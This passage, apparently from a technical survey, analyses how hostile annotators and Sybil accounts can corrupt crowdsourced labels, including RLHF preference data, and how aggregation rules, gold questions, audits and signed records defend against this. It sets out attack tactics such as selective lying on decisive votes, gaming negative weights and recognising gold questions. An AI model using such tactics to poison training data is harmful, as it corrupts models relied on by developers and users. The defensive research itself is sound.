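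When error is measured as the absolute distance from the true label (0 or 1), the best rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest votes and averages the rest. With ten votes and k = 2, seven votes for label 1 give a label of (7 − 2)/6 = 0.83. Eight or more give 1, and two or fewer give 0.

The rule is optimal only up to a certain hostile share. When the two labels are equally common and honest annotators are right 80% of the time on both, the limit works out at 37.5%. In the earlier analysis of majority vote, this was also the share above which extra votes stopped helping. Beyond the limit, the best rule ignores the votes and always gives the same answer. Below it, the regret for a hostile share γ and honest accuracy p is

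(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − 2γ)

For p = 0.8, the regret is 0.20 with no hostile votes, 0.27 when 20% of votes are hostile, and 0.50 at the limit, which is no better than a coin toss. The number of annotators doesn't appear in the formula because the worst case allows honest annotators' errors to be correlated in the most damaging way.

If error is measured as squared distance, the best rule is more cautious. With 20% hostile votes and the same honest accuracy, it never gives a label a probability above 73%, even when the vote is unanimous. To use it, the requester must also know how accurate honest annotators are and how common each label is. Without either, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%. The analysis is pessimistic, and a requester who has reason to believe that honest annotators err mostly independently can do much better.

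The requester also has to guess k, and Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that guess. In their image experiment, the rule for squared error did best against voters who always opposed the honest majority, but plain averaging beat it when a few voters answered at random.

### What protection costs

A weight cap limits the influence of any one account. It is a simple protection against an account that earns a high rating and then lies. In the earlier example, an account with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 always outvotes three honest annotators at 0.7. If the requester caps its weight at twice that of each honest annotator, it loses when all three oppose it, so a hostile account controls the label 66% of the time instead of 100%. If the account is honest, the cap lowers the accuracy of the final label only slightly, from 95% to 94.2%. In this example, the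 cap raises expected accuracy if the chance that the account is lying about the item is above about 2.4%.

Caps don't help against an adversary who splits its votes among several accounts. In the same example, two capped accounts together have the weight of four ordinary votes and outvote the three honest annotators.

It may also be wise to avoid negative weights, which make a vote count as evidence for the other label. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) extends negative weighting to more than two labels by treating a suspected liar's vote as support for all the labels it didn't choose. This recovers information from consistent liars, but an adversary who knows the rule could lie about unimportant items until their account's weight is negative, then vote for the right label on the target items, and the rule would count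 those votes toward wrong labels. Giving suspected liars a weight of zero prevents this attack but loses some information.

Trimming and filtering also remove honest dissent. If two of ten annotators notice a symptom that the others miss, a trimmed mean with k = 2 gives the same result as if nobody had noticed it, whereas a plain vote share would record 20% support. The soft penalty penalizes these two more than the others every time they are right and the crowd is wrong. A filter that removes the most influential annotators could remove an honest expert who has a high weight. If the two could be experts, sending such items to another expert is safer than trimming their votes.

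For preference labels, the loss is greater because there may be no error to correct. If 20% of people prefer a different chatbot answer, trimming 20% of the votes from each end trains the reward model as if everyone agreed. Annotators who share a dialect or a political outlook may also agree with one another more often than the rest of the crowd's votes would suggest, the pattern Traganitis and Giannakis use to identify adversaries. If the requester treats the larger group as honest, their method reduces the smaller group's votes to a single vote per item, whether its members are colluding or just disagree with the majority.

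## Task assignment, gold questions and audits

An aggregation rule works on whatever votes it receives. Before the votes arrive, the requester decides who votes on which items, how many votes one account may cast and what annotators can see. Afterwards, it can check labels, buy more votes or discard an account's votes. Each of these practices limits some attacks but not others, and some of them weaken one another.

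### Who votes on what

Random assignment stops an adversary from concentrating its votes on the items it cares about. The table gives the chance that hostile votes form a majority on a given item, assuming each vote is independently hostile.

| Hostile share of all votes | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
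| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

An adversary with 5% of the votes can almost never guarantee control of a particular label, but it still corrupts some labels through single votes, as in the 10,000-item example.

The main drawback is that annotators can't pick the subjects they know best. If the requester restricts some items to qualified people, the pool shrinks, and its hostile share may be much higher than the whole crowd's. Suppose only 20 annotators qualify for medical items and 4 of them are hostile. The chance of a hostile majority among five votes is then 3.2%, even if hostile accounts are rare in the crowd as a whole.

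Random assignment also fails if annotators can decline items freely. An adversary who wants only items from a category that makes up a tenth of the dataset has to decline about nine offers for each one accepted. Platforms can make this harder by limiting how many items an annotator may decline, and can spot it by logging the declined items.

**Hidden votes.** An adversary that can't see earlier votes can't wait for ties and break them. Hiding votes takes almost no effort, but it rules out showing annotators how their colleagues answered, and it doesn't stop insiders. A requester can also reveal the votes by accident, for example by marking a task as a tie-break. An account that receives such a task knows its vote will decide the label, so it can vote falsely only on those tasks and answer honestly elsewhere.

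**Limits on votes per account.** In the 10,000-item example, 200 annotators cast 250 votes each, and ten hostile accounts cast 5% of the votes. With a limit of 100 votes per account, the adversary would need 25 accounts for the same share. But the requester would need 500 annotators and would have fewer votes by which to judge each one. Because the limit applies to accounts rather than people, its value depends on how hard it is to get another account.

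**Spreading linked accounts.** If the requester suspects that several accounts belong to one party, it can make sure no two of them vote on the same item. With five votes per item and 2,500 hostile votes, this limits the adversary to 307 extra wrong labels, a small improvement on the 353 under random assignment alone. An honest annotator mistakenly linked to others loses very little. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of quality checks, describes a related method that uses people's past work on the same tasks to estimate how likely they are to collude, then recommends teams that are unlikely to.

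### What gold questions can measure

Gold questions let the requester measure an account's accuracy without relying on other votes. The requester can therefore use gold scores to set the account's initial weight, and later to correct that weight if it rose because the account's false votes became the accepted labels.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on the platform Figure Eight. Annotators began with a quiz of ten gold questions, then worked through pages of ten items, each with one gold question. To count as trusted, they had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% right.

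Such short tests make many mistakes in both directions. The table assumes two possible labels and a pass mark of 70%.

| Gold questions answered | Honest annotator with accuracy 0.8 fails | Someone guessing at random passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 31% |
| 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 9% | 6% |

An account that lies on only some items is much harder to catch than one that guesses. Suppose an account lies on a random 10% of its items and is right on 80% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 72%. It passes a ten-question test 70% of the time, compared with 88% for an honest annotator. The requester would need about 170 gold answers from the account to have an 80% chance of catching it while wrongly flagging 5% of honest annotators. The average annotator in the company-reviews dataset cast only 235 votes.

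If an adversary lies about only one topic, randomly chosen gold questions may not include any about that topic. When the topic makes up 1% of the dataset, a test of 20 questions has an 82% chance of containing none about it. The requester can write extra gold questions on the topics an adversary would most want to influence, but has to guess those topics correctly.

Preference labels are also hard to check, because many comparisons have no right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select comparisons with highly certain answers. These should catch inattention, but an adversary could answer all of them honestly and still lie about close comparisons, where honest people also disagree.

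The requester should also be careful with ratings that annotators earned elsewhere. *AVeCQ* (2023) presents a system that keeps annotators anonymous while tracking the quality of their work, but acknowledges that annotators check only their own ratings and have no reason to complain about one that is too high. A requester and an annotator can therefore collude to inflate the annotator's rating.

### When annotators recognise the gold questions

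Gold questions are expensive to write, so there are few of them and annotators see the same ones repeatedly. Checco and colleagues showed that annotators who pool what they have seen can work out which questions are probably gold. An attacker could then answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

Checco and colleagues simulated this on the logs of two real jobs, with annotators answering only the suspected gold questions carefully. The annotators' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70%, so the check would have let most of the bad work through. However, the simulation assumed that every annotator took part. If only 10% did, the researchers expect that these annotators would save almost no time, because they would have pooled too little information to recognise many gold questions. Lying selectively is probably a more practical way for a small hostile minority to get past a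 gold test.

In a separate experiment, real annotators knew that some questions were gold and had a tool that correctly identified which ones. They spent longer on those questions but didn't neglect the others, and average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. These annotators had no reason to corrupt the labels, so the result is little evidence of how an adversary would behave. It does suggest that being able to spot gold questions isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

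Checco and colleagues considered several remedies:

- **A larger gold set.** Raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% of questions would add about 54% to the cost of the job, on their estimate that writing a gold question is several times as expensive as answering one.
- **Keeping annotators longer.** Every new annotator has to take the opening quiz, which exposes more of the gold set.
- **Generated gold questions.** Software can produce new ones continually, but they have to differ enough from each other to be of use, which takes careful design.
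- **Comparing behaviour.** Someone who answers gold questions well and guesses on the others will agree with colleagues less on the others. Annotators who settle on a common wrong answer could avoid this check.
- **Timing.** Very fast answers may be careless, but a limit on speed also punishes honest people who work quickly.

They also tried always showing the gold question that annotators had seen least often. It made no significant difference.

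The second remedy conflicts with limits on votes per account. For example, a job might have 2,000 items, three votes on each, 100 gold questions and the default settings above. If each annotator completes nine pages after the quiz, the job needs 74 people and each gold question appears about 14 times. If a limit allows each annotator only one page, the job needs 667 people and each gold question appears about 73 times. A requester who wants low limits therefore also needs a larger gold set, or a quiz that annotators take only once for several jobs.

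### Finding accounts that belong to one party

Accounts run by the same party often give similar answers. In *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017) group annotators by how often they agree, giving less weight to pairs who labeled only a few of the same items. They then test each group by pooling its members' answers to a few gold questions. A group may have answered enough of these to be judged even when no single member has.

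In simulations with 100 annotators, 60 of them Sybil accounts, the method raised the accuracy of the final labels from 51% to 85% on items with two possible labels. It found 83% of the Sybil accounts, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were Sybils. At those rates, it would flag roughly 59 accounts, including 9 or 10 honest ones, so nearly a quarter of the 40 honest annotators would lose their work.

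When hostile accounts are rare, a larger share of the flagged accounts belong to honest people. If the same rates held in a crowd of 200 with ten Sybil accounts, the method would find about eight of them and flag about 45 honest people. The rates would probably change, and might get worse. In tests on real datasets, the method did worse when only 10% of the accounts were Sybils, because there were too few to form a clear group.

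The simulated accounts were also easy to detect because they shared answers chosen without regard to the truth. Yuan and colleagues exclude strategic attackers and suggest detecting them through other data, such as user profiles. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) mentions a later method that handles a shortage of gold questions and reportedly kept labels accurate even against strategic Sybil accounts.

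Account data includes internet addresses, devices, payment details and login times. Tahmasebian and colleagues regard detection from this data as a complement to robust aggregation, since it doesn't depend on how the accounts vote. It can therefore link accounts that have not yet submitted false labels. But an adversary can get accounts with different owners through the trade in verified accounts described earlier, and honest people may share an internet connection at home or in a labelling office.

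A falsely accused annotator can lose wages and future work, and the requester loses an honest voter, perhaps from a group that is already small. Weak evidence that two accounts are linked is enough reason to keep them off the same item, but a ban needs more, ideally a check of their answers and a chance for the annotator to respond.

### How much a random audit can find

The most direct check is to have an expert relabel some items. If a share f of the final labels is corrupt, a random sample of m items contains at least one corrupt label with probability

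1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

At f = 1%, 299 items give a 95% chance. At 0.1%, the same chance takes 2,995 items.

A wrong label found in an audit doesn't show whether the annotators behind it were careless or hostile. When three honest annotators with accuracy 0.8 vote on each item, they produce the wrong label on 10.4% of items, so a sample of 299 would contain about 31 wrong labels even without an attack.

The requester could instead test whether the share of wrong labels is higher than usual. Suppose the attack raises it from 10.4% to 11.4%. If the requester knows the normal rate exactly, it needs about 5,900 expert labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the attack, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it has to estimate the normal rate from an earlier, clean batch, it needs about 12,000 expert labels for each batch.

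Larger attacks can be detected with smaller samples. In the 10,000-item example with five votes each, hostile votes raised the error rate from 5.8% to 9.3%, and about 320 expert labels would detect the rise, though its cause would still be unclear. The expert must also be reliable, because one who errs on 2% of items will produce more false discoveries than there are corrupt labels at f = 1%.

A random audit still gives a useful estimate of overall quality, and the relabelled items can serve as gold questions in later jobs. To find an attack, the requester should choose the items to audit more carefully.

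### Auditing the votes that decided something

When each item's label is decided by a majority of five votes, any label changed by a single hostile vote has a margin of three to two. In the 10,000-item example with random assignment, about 3,330 items have that margin. Checking them all would find about 800 of the roughly 930 wrong labels, while checking the same number of items at random would find about 310.

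This works less well if an adversary can put three votes on the same item. If at least one of the two honest annotators also makes a mistake, the false label wins by four to one or better, which happens on 36% of the items, or 300 of the 833 that the adversary could take over in the example. In this case the assignment record is more revealing than the margin. If the platform assigned items at random, three particular accounts with 250 votes each would share 0.16 items on average, so three accounts that share dozens have found a way around the assignment.

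**Decisive votes by account.** The requester can also list the items where each account's side won by a single vote. In the 10,000-item example, that is about 38 of an annotator's 250 items. Only these decisive votes affect the final labels, so an account that is as accurate on them as honest annotators are adds no wrong labels overall, however often it lies elsewhere. Checking them therefore measures the damage directly. If an expert relabels ten of these items, an account that always lies will have been right on none. An honest annotator will have been right on about eight, and fewer than one in a thousand honest annotators will have been right on three or fewer.

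Checking each of 200 accounts ten times takes 2,000 checks, but each item decided by a three-to-two vote tests three accounts at once, so about 670 items could be enough. The method is much weaker against someone who wants only a few particular labels, because two or three lies among 38 decisive votes look like ordinary mistakes.

**Leaving annotators out.** When a rule estimates reliability, a tie among the other votes no longer shows which votes are decisive. The requester can instead remove one annotator, rerun the whole procedure and list the labels that change. Under Dawid-Skene, these may include labels for items that the annotator never voted on. Testing each of 200 annotators this way takes 200 runs, which cost little compared with expert labels.

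However, an account with partners can look harmless. If four of the five votes on an item are hostile, removing any one of them leaves a majority of three to one, so the label doesn't change. The requester has to remove the whole group, but it can't try every group because 200 accounts contain about 22 quadrillion possible groups of ten. It has to use account data, unusual agreement or shared assignments to find candidate groups.

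As with the influence-based filter in the previous section, an excellent annotator may also have a large effect, so an expert should check the changed labels before the requester removes anyone.

### Extra votes where they can change the label

Instead of paying an expert, the requester can buy more votes for contested items. Collecting five votes on every item, and two more wherever the result is three to two, gives the same labels as collecting seven votes on every item, because two more votes can't overturn a lead of four to one. If annotators are honest and each has an accuracy of 0.8, only 25.6% of items need the extra votes, so the requester buys an average of about half an extra vote per item rather than two.

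The extra votes give the same protection as a seven-vote majority. If one of the first five votes is hostile and the extra ones are honest, the chance of a wrong label falls from 18.1% to 9.9%. The extra annotators should come from outside any group the requester suspects, because otherwise the adversary gets more chances to vote.

An adversary can also use this policy to make the requester collect more votes. One hostile vote on an item raises the chance that it needs extra votes from 26% to 56%. In the 10,000-item example, 2,500 hostile votes, each on a different item, would add about 1,500 votes to what the requester must collect. An adversary that holds a majority on an item makes extra votes less likely, because its false label often wins by too wide a margin to trigger a review.

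For that reason, items whose labels matter most should get more votes or an expert's attention whatever the margin. Rare classes are obvious candidates.

### Records that make repair possible

A requester who discovers ten hostile accounts in the 10,000-item dataset can delete their 2,500 votes, buy 2,500 replacements and recompute the labels. The replacements equal only a twentieth of the original votes, but the requester must know who cast each vote. If only the final labels remain, the requester can't tell which ones the accounts affected and may have to relabel everything.

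The useful record contains:

- every raw vote, with a stable identifier for the annotator and the time of the vote
- the items offered to each annotator, including those they declined
- the gold questions in use and the answers to them
- the version and settings of the aggregation rule, including its starting point
- the set of final labels that went into each trained model.

The last two let the requester reproduce the old labels, see which ones change and decide which models to retrain.

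The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and five partner agencies recommend keeping a cryptographically signed, append-only record of changes to AI data, explicitly including data for RLHF. The person who makes a revision should sign it. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes. These measures address insiders and compromised tools that edit stored labels. They can't expose a hostile vote cast through the normal interface, because the record will correctly show that the account cast it.

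NSA also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing *known* to be compromised. A labelling vendor that never looked for hostile votes could honestly sign such a certificate. The requester would learn more from the raw votes and the vendor's audit results.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), revised guidance issued with agencies in several other countries, adds advice to quarantine and test AI data before using it internally. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the joint guidance also tells organisations to identify suppliers and subcontractors, and gives audit rights as an example of a contract term. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly urges developers to "Know Your Supplier". In labelling, the supply chain may run from a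 vendor through a subcontractor to someone renting another person's account, so an audit right that covers only the vendor's final labels would not reveal who produced them.

More detailed controls are still to come. In January, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, circulated an outline for securing predictive AI systems. Its wider project is to cover training and test data, among other components.

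Data protection law, however, limits the records organisations can keep. Votes tied to a person, an internet address or a payment account are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to collect no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the regulation still applies while someone can connect the codes to people. The NSA guidance recommends data minimisation, anonymisation and secure deletion as well as a permanent record.

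One compromise is to store votes under random codes, keep the table that links codes to identities separately, and delete that table sooner than the votes. The requester can still recompute the labels without one code's votes after the deletion, but can no longer discover that two codes shared a payment account. It should therefore look for linked accounts before deleting the table and store only a group number with each code. If new evidence of a link turns up later, the requester can check it only against the votes.
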